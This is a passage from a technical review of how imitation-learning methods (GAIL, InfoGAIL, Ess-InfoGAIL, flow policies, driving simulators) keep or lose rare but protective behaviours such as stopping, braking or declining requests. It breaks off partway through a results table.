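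Ghasemipour and colleagues had a different reason to expect mode seeking to help. If the quality of a run depends on how likely the demonstrator is to produce it, an imitator with few demonstrations should concentrate on the most typical behavior. Their comparison of the forward and reverse versions of AIRL neither supported nor refuted this. In their experience, either version could beat the other with enough tuning.

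An imitator can also minimize reverse KL, and so could drop modes, without adversarial training. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* derives an upper bound on reverse KL that training can lower step by step. The reward still comes from a classifier, but it compares the demonstrator with the imitator's previous policy, and a penalty discourages large departures from that policy. With a perfect classifier, each step improves the imitator even if the policy changes a lot. The paper shows that AIRL is a case of this method.

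### When one of the modes is stopping

Passing on the left and passing on the right are equally safe, so losing either does little harm. Now suppose the demonstrator also stops before the tree in 5 percent of runs, and passes on the left in 47.5 percent and on the right in 47.5 percent. If an imitator always takes the same act, and that act has probability p in the demonstrations, its reverse KL is ln(1/p). If it keeps several acts in the demonstrator's proportions, p is their combined probability.

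| Imitator | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on both sides, never stops | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Passes on the left or stops, never passes on the right | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Always passes on the left | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Always stops | 3.00 | 0.59 |

Stopping is the worst choice under both divergences if the imitator can keep only one mode, and it is the mode to drop if the imitator can keep two. Forward KL is infinite for all four imitators, so it can't be used to choose between them.

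Passing the tree can have a lower reverse KL than stopping even when the imitator crashes far more often than the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator hits the tree once in a million runs, while an imitator that always aims left hits it once in a hundred. The imitator's reverse KL is about 0.82, still far below the 3.00 for always stopping. It would have to crash in about 21 percent of runs before stopping had the lower divergence. Always stopping would never get the imitator past the tree, but the calculation shows that minimizing reverse KL selects the typical mode, not the safest one.

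Every f-divergence has this limitation because its formula contains only the frequencies p and q. This includes the divergence that the 2020 method f-GAIL learns together with its policy.

Small data sets make the problem worse. With 50 recorded runs, the chance that none includes a stop is 8 percent. If none does, the reverse KL calculated from those runs is infinite for stopping, just as it is for hitting the tree. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that you can't tell from a finite sample which acts the demonstrator never takes.

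Forward KL does not reliably restore a neglected act either, because its effect depends on how the algorithm turns the divergence into a reward. Suppose the imitator's stopping rate has fallen to 0.5 percent, a tenth of the demonstrator's. In Ke and colleagues' forward-KL algorithm, a perfect discriminator gives each act a reward of p/q, the demonstrator's probability of the act divided by the imitator's, so stopping earns 10 and passing earns about 0.95. Ghasemipour and colleagues' forward version of AIRL uses −(p/q) log(p/q) instead. Stopping then earns −23 and passing earns 0.04, so the next policy update makes stopping even rarer. Ghasemipour and colleagues note that this reward severely penalizes acts that the demonstrator performs more often than the imitator. They suggest that the policy covers the demonstrator's behavior starting from its improbable regions. This may work for a policy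 whose behavior is very varied at the start, but it would not bring back a stop that the imitator has nearly lost.

The argument for dropping modes is sound when the demonstrated modes are about equally safe, the imitator can't represent them all, and the behavior between them is dangerous. Ke and colleagues limit their claim to tasks in which the dominant mode is desirable. Even then, the conditions have to stay the same after training, because an imitator that has learned only to pass on the left has no alternative when a parked car blocks that side.

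The argument fails when the rare mode is the fallback that makes the others acceptable. An exception is a stop prompted by something the imitator can also see, such as a cyclist beyond the tree. Passing anyway then makes reverse KL infinite, as ignoring the fraud warning did for the clerk's imitator. The risk is greatest when the imitator can't see the reason for stopping, or when its policy can't act differently depending on whether that reason is present.

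Ke and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, a remedy that avoids the choice between covering modes and dropping them. The designer could keep the forward-KL loss, which makes recorded actions probable, and add a penalty for breaking a constraint that the demonstrator is known to respect, such as not hitting obstacles. Training would then discourage hitting the tree without discouraging stopping.

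### Policies that can keep both sides

The policy faces this forced choice because it represents actions with a bell curve, and newer policies can represent much more complicated distributions. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) compared several such policies with ordinary regression, which predicts one course of action for each observation. All of them learned from recorded demonstrations without a discriminator.

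One of their experiments is nearly a physical version of the tree. A surgical robot had to grasp a piece of bowel tissue in a model abdomen without touching a sensitive region that represented something like a tumor. The robot could grasp safely on either side of the region, and the 90 demonstrations used each side 45 times. Each policy had 20 attempts.

| Policy | Sides used | Grasped the sensitive region | Succeeded |
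|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | neither | 20 | 0 |
| Latent code, collapsed in training | one | 2 | 17 |
| Latent code chosen by a flow model | both, unevenly | 0 | 16 |
| Flow policy | both, about equally | 1 | 19 |

A flow policy, like a diffusion policy, transforms random noise into actions step by step. The results support Ke and colleagues on the main point, since the policy that collapsed to one side did far better than the one that averaged. But the flow policy kept both sides without becoming noticeably less safe, so avoiding averaging did not require dropping a side. With 20 attempts each, the differences among the last three policies are too small to rank them.

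On harder tasks, a policy could cover nearly every mode and still fail often. In four simulated navigation tasks, Datres and colleagues had each policy plan an entire path around obstacles from a single picture. The regression policy failed every time. With two or four equally common routes, the flow policy succeeded in more than 90 percent of attempts. With 16 routes, it found nearly all of them but succeeded less than half the time, because many of its paths fell between valid routes.

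Datres and colleagues trace part of this to the smoothness of the policy. Some of the random noise leads to a left pass and some to a right pass. If a small change in the noise can cause only a small change in the path, noise values between the two groups lead to paths between the two sides. They prove that

L · B ≥ (N − 1) · (Δ/2) · φ(Φ⁻¹(τ))

L is the fastest rate at which the path can change with the noise, B is the probability of a path outside every mode, and Δ is the smallest gap between modes. N is the number of modes whose probability exceeds τ, while φ and Φ⁻¹ are the density and quantile function of the standard bell curve. Suppose a policy passes the tree on each side more than 40 percent of the time. If L is twice Δ, at least 9.7 percent of its paths belong to neither side. If L is 20 times Δ, the minimum falls to 1 percent. Methods that stabilize training by making a network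 smoother can therefore make the policy more likely to drop modes or hit the tree.

Policies with a latent code can collapse for another reason. Their training includes a KL term with weight β that discourages the code from storing information about the demonstrated action. But to reproduce K equally common modes without error, the code must carry at least ln K nats of that information. On the task with two routes, success was 90 percent at β = 0.1, 17 percent at about 0.3, and zero from about 0.6 upward. With four routes, it fell from 94 percent at 0.01 to zero at 0.04. ACT, a widely used robot policy of this type, has a default β of 10. Datres and colleagues think this probably leaves it with a single mode.

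Longer training can also remove a mode that a policy has already learned. In a simulated task of pushing two blocks in either order, the flow policy used both orders about equally after 200 passes through the data and reached an average of 1.61 of the 2 goals. After 1,000 passes, it always followed the same order and averaged only 0.47 goals. The policy lost a mode and performed much worse, so this was not the safe failure Ke and colleagues describe.

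Many standard benchmarks would not reveal such losses. Datres and colleagues estimated how many distinct courses of action the demonstrations contain for a given state, and found averages between 1.0 and 1.2 in five common sets of simulated robot tasks. Regression remained competitive on most of them. Despite the low averages, the demonstrations may still branch at a few points, often near the start of a run, after which only one sensible continuation remains.

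In both the grasping and the navigation experiments, the demonstrated modes were equally common, so the results do not show whether an expressive policy would keep a rare one. The study's measures would probably also miss the loss of a rare mode. The estimate of the number of modes leaves out any mode with a probability below 2.5 percent, which would exclude the clerk's refusals. For latent codes, Datres and colleagues aimed to reproduce the demonstrated mode at least 90 percent of the time. An imitator that copied every left and right pass but never stopped before the tree would meet that target with a score of 95 percent.

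## Unequal demonstrations: what happens when one behavior is rare

In most of the experiments described so far, the demonstrator showed every mode about equally often, but cautious acts are seldom as common as other acts. Researchers measure this imbalance with the imbalance ratio, which is the number of samples of the most common mode divided by the number of samples of the rarest. For the payments clerk, who declines 2 percent of requests, the ratio is 49.

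Ratios like this are a problem for InfoGAIL, which rewards a policy for making its latent code recognizable. InfoGAIL draws the code from a uniform distribution, so an imitator that used one of two codes for refusals would decline half of all requests.

### What it costs to give refusals a code

Suppose there are K equally likely codes, and each code always produces the same act. If one code produces refusals, the imitator declines 1/K of requests. If none does, the imitator never declines, and its codes can stand for different ways of handling a request, such as different letters to the applicant. Assume that handled requests split evenly among the codes available for them, so that the split itself adds no divergence. The Jensen-Shannon divergence from the clerk is then:

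| Number of codes | Refusal rate if one code declines | Divergence if one code declines | Divergence if no code declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.177 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.047 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| 50 | 2% | 0 | 0.007 |

With two codes, the imitator's loss is 25 times as high if it keeps refusals as if it drops them. Keeping them becomes the better option at 15 codes, and with 50 the imitator can match the clerk exactly. In general, giving a rare act its own code results in a lower loss than dropping it only if the code's probability is less than about 3.4 times the act's frequency. For an act that the clerk performs once in a thousand requests, that would take about 300 codes.

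The mutual-information bonus doesn't change this comparison, because splitting handled requests into recognizable groups gives the same bonus as separating out the refusals. The bonus would matter if all handled requests looked identical, since only refusals could then make the codes distinguishable. In that case, with two codes, a refusal code would add 0.34 to GAIL's objective, which counts the divergence twice, while the bonus would subtract 0.69 times its weight λ₁. If λ₁ were above about 0.49, the best imitator would have a refusal code and would decline half of all requests.

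The result also depends on each code producing a single act. An imitator that declines 2 percent of requests under both codes has a divergence of zero. It still refuses some requests without a separate code for refusal, but the user can't select those refusals and the bonus gives the policy no reason to keep them. The calculation also doesn't apply when a fraud warning shows which requests to decline, because the imitator can learn to respond to the warning under every code.

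InfoGAN, the image generator from which InfoGAIL takes its bonus, has the same difficulty. Ojha, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Elastic-InfoGAN*, trained it on handwritten digits, some much more common than others. With ten equally likely codes, several produced a mixture of digits or duplicated one another. Setting the codes' probabilities to the true frequencies hardly helped. Ojha and colleagues scored the codes by normalized mutual information (NMI), which is 0 if the codes are unrelated to the true categories and 1 if each code corresponds to exactly one category. The score rose from 0.777 to 0.783 on digits and from 0.666 to 0.694 on faces, and it fell on three sets of object pictures.

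A code can have the right probability and still represent the wrong feature. In the digit experiments, codes could represent the slant of a digit instead of its identity. For the clerk's imitator, a code with a probability of 2 percent could represent refusals or anything else that happens in 2 percent of requests, such as payments in a foreign currency. Ojha and colleagues therefore learned the probabilities during training and also trained the classifier to treat altered copies of the same image as alike. This raised the score on digits to 0.889.

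### Ess-InfoGAIL

In 2023, Fu, Tang and colleagues, in *Ess-InfoGAIL*, brought the learnable code to imitation and combined it with a small set of labeled demonstrations.

The method starts with adjustable probabilities p₁ to p_K for the K codes. Drawing one code out of K is an abrupt choice, which gives gradient-based training no slope to follow. Fu and colleagues replaced it with the Gumbel-Softmax distribution:

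cᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

Each g is a random number from a fixed distribution. A small τ puts nearly all the weight on one code, but the result still changes smoothly with the probabilities. Training can therefore raise or lower each code's probability until the imitator's mix of behaviors resembles the demonstrator's.

Labels tie each code to a mode. Depending on the task, 0.5 to 2 percent of the data is labeled with its mode. The classifier Q is trained to predict these labels and to recover the codes from the imitator's behavior. To get the bonus under the third code, the policy has to behave in a way that Q associates with the third label.

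The clustering term rewards Q for assigning each state-action pair in the unlabeled demonstrations clearly to one mode, and penalizes it if the share of pairs assigned to each mode differs from the learned code probabilities. Without the penalty, Q could earn the reward by assigning every pair to the same mode.

The written objective includes the entropy of the code, H(c), which was constant in InfoGAIL. Once the code's probabilities can change, this term favors the uniform distribution that the method is meant to replace, because entropy is largest when the probabilities are equal. In practice, Fu and colleagues trained this part of the objective with an ordinary classification loss, which has no H(c) term.

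Their most detailed tests used Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. In the demonstrations, the arm reached for six targets spaced evenly around a circle, and the policy received no information about which target to choose. In the main comparison, the two most common targets had ten times as many samples as the next two and 100 times as many as the two rarest. GAIL and InfoGAIL reached only a few of the targets. The other four tasks were drawing circles, pushing an object, and controlling a two-legged walker and a humanoid.

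| Method | NMI on Reacher | Average NMI on five tasks | Reward on Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| InfoGAIL | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| Learned code probabilities, no labels | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| ACGAIL, with every demonstration labeled | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL without learned probabilities | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

The reward in the last column gives each target equal weight, so a policy can't score well by reaching only the common ones. Learning the code's probabilities made almost no difference without labels and raised the average NMI by only 0.04 with them. In these tasks, the uniform code therefore matters less than one might expect from the calculation, and most of the improvement comes from the labels.

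The version without learned probabilities also shows that these scores don't measure whether the arm goes to each target as often as in the demonstrations. Each of the two rarest targets made up about 0.45 percent of the demonstrations. If that version drew its six codes equally often and each code reached its own target, the arm would go to each rare target in 17 percent of episodes, 37 times as often as in the demonstrations. This isn't a problem for an arm that reaches wherever the user wants, but an imitator of a clerk would be useless if it declined 37 times as often as the clerk did.

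### From a ratio of 20 to a ratio of 200

Fu and colleagues then varied the imbalance ratio on Reacher while keeping 0.5 percent of the data labeled. As the ratio rose from 20 to 200, NMI fell from 0.328 to 0.291 for InfoGAIL and from 0.704 to 0.625 for Ess-InfoGAIL. Ess-InfoGAIL at a ratio of 200 still scored almost twice as high as InfoGAIL at 20.

InfoGAIL's decline of 0.037 is smaller than the standard deviation between training runs, which was 0.040 at the highest ratio. InfoGAIL was already doing badly at a ratio of 20, where the rarest targets made up about 2 percent of the data, roughly the share of the clerk's refusals. The experiment had no balanced condition, so it can't show how much of this poor performance came from imbalance. Vahabpour and colleagues found that InfoGAIL was also weak when modes were equally common, and Hausman and colleagues trained GAIL policies on a robot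 arm that lost modes without such an imbalance.

Another test varied the number of targets from 2 to 12. InfoGAIL stayed near 0.3 throughout, with only 0.329 at two targets, while Ess-InfoGAIL fell from 0.711 to 0.613. Fu and colleagues describe the imbalance ratio as fixed at 100, but the proportions they list give a ratio of 20 for two targets and 40 for four. The imbalance therefore changed along with the number of modes in those cases.

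In the ratio experiment, a rare target also had fewer unlabeled examples as its share fell. At a ratio of 200, each of the rarest targets had only about two unlabeled episodes. The labeled set held the same amount of data for every target, about ten episodes each at the default setting, so Ess-InfoGAIL had around five times as many labeled as unlabeled examples of the rarest behavior. Its resistance to imbalance came partly from these extra examples, which a person had picked out. Fu and colleagues suggest that the balanced labels explain why their method beat ACGAIL, which had labels for all the data but in the original, unequal proportions.

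NMI also needs careful interpretation because it measures how well the codes separate the modes, not how often the imitator produces each one. If one code always handles requests and the other always declines them, the clerk's imitator has an NMI of 1 even if it declines half of all requests. An imitator that declines exactly 2 percent of requests under both codes copies the clerk perfectly but has an NMI of 0.

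A low score doesn't prove that modes are missing, either. If six codes reliably led to only two targets, three codes to each, the NMI would be about 0.56 in its usual form, which divides the shared information by the average of the two entropies. InfoGAIL scored much lower, so the arm probably left out some targets and also went to different targets under the same code. Errors by the classifier that identified the targets could also have lowered the score.

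### Rewarding only the right mode

*BAGAIL* (2024) notes that most imitation methods for several modes need roughly equal amounts of data for each. Otherwise, a policy may collapse or learn only the mode with the most data. BAGAIL changes the discriminator's output so that the policy earns a reward only for behavior that looks real and belongs to the requested mode. Training starts with behavioral cloning conditioned on the mode.

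For the clerk's imitator, this would counter the vanishing gradient in the same way as conditioning the discriminator on a demonstration, because declining can become the usual behavior under its own code. Starting from a cloned policy should make refusals common under that code from the beginning. *BAGAIL* reports that the imitator performed nearly as well as the demonstrator in each mode, with more stable results than other methods. The method requires knowing which mode each demonstration shows.

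In *Learning Diverse Natural Behaviors for Enhancing the Agility of Quadrupedal Robots*, Fu, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran a more demanding test on a real four-legged robot. They trained it on recordings of dogs walking, pacing, trotting, cantering and jumping. Dogs spend far more time walking than jumping. The researchers labeled less than 5 percent of the recordings by hand and duplicated labeled examples to even out the gaits. They kept the clustering idea from Ess-InfoGAIL, but had the classifier label the remaining recordings and used the share of each gait it found as the code's probabilities.

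Those shares can be badly wrong for a rare mode. If a classifier mislabeled 8 percent of the clerk's refusals and 8 percent of the handled requests, it would estimate a refusal rate of 9.7 percent instead of 2 percent, because handled requests are far more common. An imitator that used this estimate would refuse nearly five times as often as the clerk. An underestimate could eliminate refusals completely.

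The 2025 method separated the five gaits better than GAIL, InfoGAIL and ACGAIL did. InfoGAIL sometimes treated a fast trot and a slow trot as different behaviors, much as the clerk's imitator could use its codes for different ways of handling a request. The robot trained with the 2025 method learned to jump on command and completed a randomized obstacle course in more than 78 percent of attempts.

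However, besides the labels and duplicated examples, Fu and colleagues gave the policy a separate reward for reaching the commanded height in a jump. Because the rare gait had this extra support, its survival doesn't show that imitation alone would have kept it. The policy that steered the robot through the course could choose only among trotting, cantering and jumping. The researchers left out walking, arguably the most careful of the five gaits, because the aim was speed.

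### A small share or too few examples?

Rare behavior also suffers when there is no discriminator. Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025), in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, analyzed demonstrations in which each situation calls for its own behavior. Behavioral cloning weights the error on each behavior by its share of the data, ρᵢ. If the total loss, measured as a KL divergence, is L, then

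average loss on behavior i ≤ L/ρᵢ

The loss on a behavior that makes up 2 percent of the demonstrations can be 50 times the total loss. A policy with a total loss of only 0.01 nats could have a loss of 0.5 nats on that behavior and still look well trained.

Much smaller imbalances lowered success rates in their experiments. A simulated robot arm learned from 63 demonstrations of picking up a block on the left, in the middle or on the right of a table. Reducing the demonstrations for one location from 21 to 9, while raising the other two to 27 each, significantly lowered the success rate for that location. In another task, the arm had to open a drawer if a light was on and move a slider if it was off. Reducing either behavior from 15 of the 30 demonstrations to 10 significantly lowered its success rate.

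These behaviors are more like braking for a child than waiting at an ordinary gap, because the state determines the correct action. Rarity can therefore weaken a response even when the policy can observe exactly what should trigger it. But the total number of demonstrations was fixed, so the rare behavior had both fewer examples and a smaller share of the demonstrations, and either could have caused the loss of that behavior.

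*MOSS* (2026) comes closer to separating the two. It trains robots with flow policies, which involve no discriminator, and lets the user request a mode. In three tasks, the researchers trained it on 10 demonstrations of a rare mode and 90 of a common one, then tested only the rare mode. A comparison policy learned from the same 10 rare demonstrations alone. MOSS performed well in the rare mode after relatively few exposures to it, and its lead over the comparison policy was especially clear in pushing a cube. The common demonstrations apparently taught movements that the rare mode could reuse. The two policies also had different designs, which may account for some of the lead, but the result suggests that a small share does little harm if there are enough examples and the user can request the mode.

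Reweighting the data is the simplest remedy when a behavior makes up a small share of the demonstrations. Parekh and colleagues first consider giving every behavior equal weight, and point out that this assumes all behaviors are equally hard and need equal precision. Whether equal weighting is safe also depends on whether the imitator can see what triggers the rare behavior. If the clerk declines requests that carry a visible warning, giving those requests half the total weight doesn't change the ideal policy, which is to decline them and handle the rest. If refusals look arbitrary, equal weights teach the imitator to decline half of all requests.

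### What image generators left out

Earlier studies of image generators are often taken as evidence that adversarial training drops rare content first. They support a weaker conclusion.

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) compared 10,000 generated images with 10,000 real ones, using a program that labels the objects in a picture. A GAN trained on photographs of churches produced too few people, cars and fences. When Bau and colleagues had it reconstruct real photographs, it left these objects out rather than drawing them badly. A viewer who looked only at the generated images would have seen nothing wrong.

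Rarity alone did not explain the omissions. Bau and colleagues studied mainly the more common types of object and attributed the omissions to difficulty, since a generator can produce convincing images on average while skipping what is hard to draw. One of the models they trained on bedrooms even produced too few beds. A newer model, StyleGAN, matched the number of beds but still generated too few people.

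Yu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Inclusive GAN*, focused on minorities in a set of celebrity photographs. They attribute mode dropping to the direction in which a GAN matches images. Each generated image moves toward some real mode, but nothing ensures that every real mode attracts a generated image, so the less popular ones can end up with none. In their experiments, coverage was worse for minority groups with varied appearances, so the effects of rarity and difficulty are again hard to separate. Their remedy adds a loss that matches in the other direction, by finding the closest generated image to each real one and moving it closer. A version for minorities applies this loss only to a group that the user must specify.

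Diffusion models, which have no discriminator, also have trouble with rare categories. *Contrastive Conditional-Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model* (2025) found that a standard diffusion model trained on unequal numbers of images per category failed to produce recognizable pretzels and oranges, and for some other rare categories mostly reproduced its training images. *CORAL* (2025) traced poor results on rare categories to overlap between their representations in the network and those of common categories. A similar overlap could explain why an imitator would fail to brake for a child.

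### Protective acts that nobody has listed

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that Ess-InfoGAIL needs a fixed number of modes and a few labeled examples of each. BAGAIL and the 2025 robot also rely on predefined categories. InfoGAIL doesn't need labels, but its user must specify the number of modes, as Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note. A designer who knows that refusals matter can collect and label some, but the records may also contain behaviors nobody has thought to name, such as a driver's habit of hesitating at a particular kind of junction.

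The bonus can even discourage such an act. Suppose a designer lists two modes, passing a tree on the left and passing it on the right, but the demonstrator occasionally stops. If the imitator stops in the same way under both codes, Q can assign the correct code a probability of only 0.5. The bonus for each step of stopping is then log 0.5, or −0.69, compared with −0.05 for a step of passing where Q assigns the correct code a probability of 0.95. With the reward −log(1 − D), a step that the discriminator can't distinguish from the demonstrator's (D = 0.5) earns 0.69, so at a weight of 1 the bonus cancels the entire reward for stopping.

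The imitator could avoid this loss by stopping under only one of the codes. The clustering term in Ess-InfoGAIL encourages this because it trains Q to assign every unlabeled example clearly to one of the listed modes. Stopping would then remain as an unusual form of "passing on the left," and a user who always chose the other code would never see it.

Finding rare behaviors that nobody has listed is a separate problem, which researchers have begun to study in image generation. *RAIGen* (2026) searches a diffusion model's internal representations for rare attributes without needing a list in advance. According to the paper, a rare attribute could be anything from a viewpoint to a hair texture, so there are no fixed categories to count. Other methods amplify whatever is statistically rare. In one test reported in *RAIGen*, such a method made animals more common in images generated from a request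 for a photo of an assistant. A similar search through driving records might find hesitation at junctions, but it might equally find unusual radio settings, and someone would still have to decide which of them protects people.

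## Human drivers: braking, yielding and variety in simulated traffic

Recorded highway traffic is a good place to look for rare protective acts because it shows ordinary people braking, keeping their distance and letting others merge. Researchers train models to imitate these drivers mainly to populate simulators for testing self-driving cars. If the simulated drivers are more reckless or more timid than real ones, the tests will be misleading.

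### One imitator among recorded cars

In *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*, Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017) applied GAIL to the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) recordings. This public data set, recorded at ten frames per second, covers 45 minutes of traffic on each of two California highways, US 101 in Los Angeles and Interstate 80 near San Francisco. The traffic ranges from free-flowing to fully congested.

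In each simulated scene, the imitator took over one car and controlled its acceleration and turning. The other cars repeated their recorded movements, except that a car about to hit the imitator from behind braked. A run lasted ten seconds but ended early if the imitator crashed, left the road or drove backward.

Kuefler and colleagues compared GAIL with behavioral cloning, two simpler statistical models and a rule-based driver. One of the statistical models, the static Gaussian, draws every action from the same bell curve, whatever the traffic. The rule-based driver sets its acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead, and changes lanes when a formula favors it. They simulated 1,000 scenes 20 times with each model and measured four things:

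- the share of runs with a collision
- the average time spent more than a meter outside the road
- the frequency of braking harder than 3 meters per second squared
- the number of lane changes

The paper plots these rates beside those of the human drivers but does not list the numbers. The best GAIL policy, which had a memory of earlier observations, came closest to the human data on everything except hard braking. Kuefler and colleagues explain that it "rarely takes extreme actions," which implies that it braked hard less often than people did.

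GAIL also had the lowest collision and off-road rates of any method except the rule-based driver. This is weaker evidence of successful imitation than it seems, because the reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive and a crash ended the run. The imitator therefore earned more reward by avoiding crashes, even if it learned nothing from the human drivers, just as the one-legged robot in the earlier experiment earned more by staying upright.

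The shortage of hard braking could mean that GAIL neglects rare actions, but the imitator may also have met fewer emergencies than the human drivers did, or detected them earlier.

### Why hard braking is a poor measure of caution

Suppose a car is 20 meters behind a slower one and closing at 10 meters per second. If the driver brakes at once, a steady 2.5 meters per second squared is just enough to avoid a collision. If the driver reacts half a second later, only 15 meters remain and the car must brake at 3.3 meters per second squared. Only the later braking counts as a hard brake, although braking earlier is more cautious.

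A low hard-brake rate can also mean that a driver doesn't react at all. The static Gaussian never braked hard and often crashed. Kuefler and colleagues used the hard-brake rate to gauge how often dangerous situations arose, partly because the recorded cars could not respond properly to the imitator, which made collisions artificially common. Even the rule-based driver, which should never crash, had about the same collision rate as the best GAIL policy.

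A test of caution would have to compare human drivers and imitators in the same situation. It could measure how large a gap each leaves behind the car ahead and when each begins to brake as that car slows.

### A hundred imitators on one road

A policy that learns to drive among recorded cars may fail when it controls all the traffic, because one car's small errors disturb its neighbors. Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation*, therefore trained a single policy network to drive many cars at once, gradually raising the number to 100. Each car acted on its own observations.

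They compared this method, called PS-GAIL, with a GAIL policy that had learned to control one car. Each policy drove 100 cars in twenty-second runs on the NGSIM highways. PS-GAIL caused fewer collisions, spent less time off the road and braked hard less often than the single-car policy, whose driving worsened quickly as it controlled more cars.

When these imitation-trained cars drove together, more hard braking was associated with worse driving. The shortage of hard braking in the 2017 experiment is therefore difficult to interpret as lost caution, because the rate of hard braking depends on how often the cars endanger one another as well as on how they respond.

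The next version discouraged hard braking directly. In *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior*, Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2019) call their method reward augmented imitation learning (RAIL), which is different from risk-averse imitation learning, also abbreviated RAIL. It adds a penalty R for colliding or leaving the road, and half that penalty for braking harder than 3 meters per second squared. A smoother version begins to apply penalties when a car brakes at 2 meters per second squared or comes within half a meter of the road's edge. The researchers trained the policies on 15 minutes of traffic from US 101 and tested them on the other 30 minutes.

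RAIL reduced collisions, off-road driving and hard braking compared with PS-GAIL. Its cars also came closer to the human averages for lane changes and for the time gap to the car ahead, neither of which the penalties targeted. The time gap measures caution more directly than hard braking does, though an average can hide the loss of unusually careful drivers. As in the 2018 paper, the text gives no numerical rates and does not indicate whether the imitators braked hard more or less often than people.

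Bhattacharyya and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, strict constraints of this kind do no harm if the demonstrators already obey them. Otherwise, the imitator cannot recover the forbidden part of the demonstrators' behavior. People rarely drive off the highway, so forbidding it excludes little of what they do. But they sometimes need to brake hard, so a designer who penalizes hard braking may remove a protective behavior that the imitator would otherwise have learned.

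If the penalty for hard braking applies at every time step, as it seems to in the formula, one second of hard braking adds a penalty of 5R before discounting. A collision adds R for each step in which the cars overlap. The imitator could therefore receive a smaller penalty for a brief crash than for the emergency stop that would have prevented it.

*Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues, 2020) brought these experiments together. They reported that RAIL followed the recorded drivers more closely than PS-GAIL or single-car GAIL over twenty seconds, and they again classed hard braking as undesirable. The shared policy also learns an average of the recorded drivers if they differ in ways it can't observe, so it may understate both the caution of careful drivers and the recklessness of reckless ones.

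### Inferring a driver's style

A latent code could keep different driving styles separate. InfoGAIL draws this code at random at the start of each run. In a traffic simulator, however, the imitator often takes over a car that a recorded driver has been controlling, and a random code could make a patient driver suddenly aggressive.

Kuefler and Kochenderfer (2017) addressed this with Burn-InfoGAIL in *Burn-In Demonstrations for Multi-Modal Imitation Learning*. The classifier Q assigns each of the 50 state-action pairs from the preceding five seconds of driving to one of four styles. The most frequent style becomes the code, and the policy continues the drive with that code.

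Q now assigns the code that it must later identify from the imitator's driving, so it can succeed by assigning every driver the same code. This happened when Kuefler and Kochenderfer gave no weight to the variety of codes. Q recovered its own codes perfectly, but they contained no information about the drivers' true styles. The problem was solved by adding a large bonus for using all four codes equally often.

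Like InfoGAIL's uniform codes, the bonus assumes that the styles are equally common. Kuefler and Kochenderfer suggest allowing for uneven distributions in future work.

The demonstrators were rule-based drivers on a simulated oval track, so the experiment does not show whether the method works on human driving styles. Aggressive drivers were fast and followed closely, passive drivers were slow and kept long distances, "speeders" were fast but kept long distances, and "tailgaters" were slow but followed closely.

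On drives that Q had not seen, the codes it assigned had an adjusted mutual information of 0.38 with the true styles, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. InfoGAIL scored 0.16, and a classifier trained on the correct labels scored 0.95. One of Burn-InfoGAIL's codes produced slow drives with few lane changes, so the model reproduced the passive style at least roughly.

GAIL without a code matched each driver's style for about ten seconds, then drifted toward an average. Kuefler and Kochenderfer attribute the drift to GAIL's mode-seeking nature, but a mode-seeking policy should settle on one style instead of blending several. The 2017 highway tests lasted only ten seconds, so they could have missed this drift.

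The researchers also let each imitator drive for 30 seconds without stopping the run after a crash. They reported the share of time steps spent in three dangerous conditions:

| Imitator | Off the road | In a collision | Driving backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn-InfoGAIL | 7.4% | 6.1% | 0% |
| InfoGAIL | 3.3% | 9.9% | 12.6% |
| GAIL | 16.5% | 5.9% | 17.7% |
| VAE, without practice in the simulator | 75.6% | 2.1% | 0% |

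The VAE's low collision rate is hardly evidence of careful driving, because the VAE was off the road three quarters of the time. The paper does not report hard braking or give the corresponding rates for the rule-based drivers.

### Discarding implausible futures

A discriminator can also select behavior after the policy has proposed it. *Symphony* (Igl, Kim and colleagues, 2022), from the self-driving company Waymo, uses this approach in a simulator that runs several possible continuations of a scene in parallel. Every two seconds, the simulator discards the half that the discriminator rates least realistic and copies the rest. It scores each car by its least realistic moment since the previous selection, so one odd movement can eliminate an otherwise plausible continuation.

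Repeated selection removes crashes, but it can also remove unusual behavior. Suppose a driver waits cautiously in 2 percent of continuations. If each selection keeps 40 percent of those continuations and 50 percent of all continuations, the share with cautious waits falls to about 0.8 percent after four selections. A discriminator can cause this loss by scoring other behavior only slightly higher. Training makes the loss more persistent because the policy also learns from the surviving continuations.

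Symphony protects variety by choosing a goal, in the form of a route (a sequence of lane segments), before the selection starts. A separate network proposes the route, with probabilities learned by supervised training on the recorded routes and not from the discriminator. All continuations in one search share the same route, so the selection cannot favor an easy route over a difficult one. The driving policy and the discriminator both receive the route as input.

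Igl and colleagues trained the method on 1.1 million recorded scenes from Waymo's data and tested it on 10,000. In each ten-second simulation, the policy controlled Waymo's car and one other vehicle. They tried selection and goals with behavioral cloning and with MGAIL. MGAIL is a version of GAIL that sends gradients through the simulator, so the policy learns how to change its actions instead of receiving only a score.

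The variety measure compares the turns that recorded and simulated drivers took where lanes branch. It is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two groups' distributions of branch curvature, so a lower value means a closer match.

| Method | Runs with a collision | Time off the road | Turn mismatch (× 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 16.65% | 2.16% | 2.82 |
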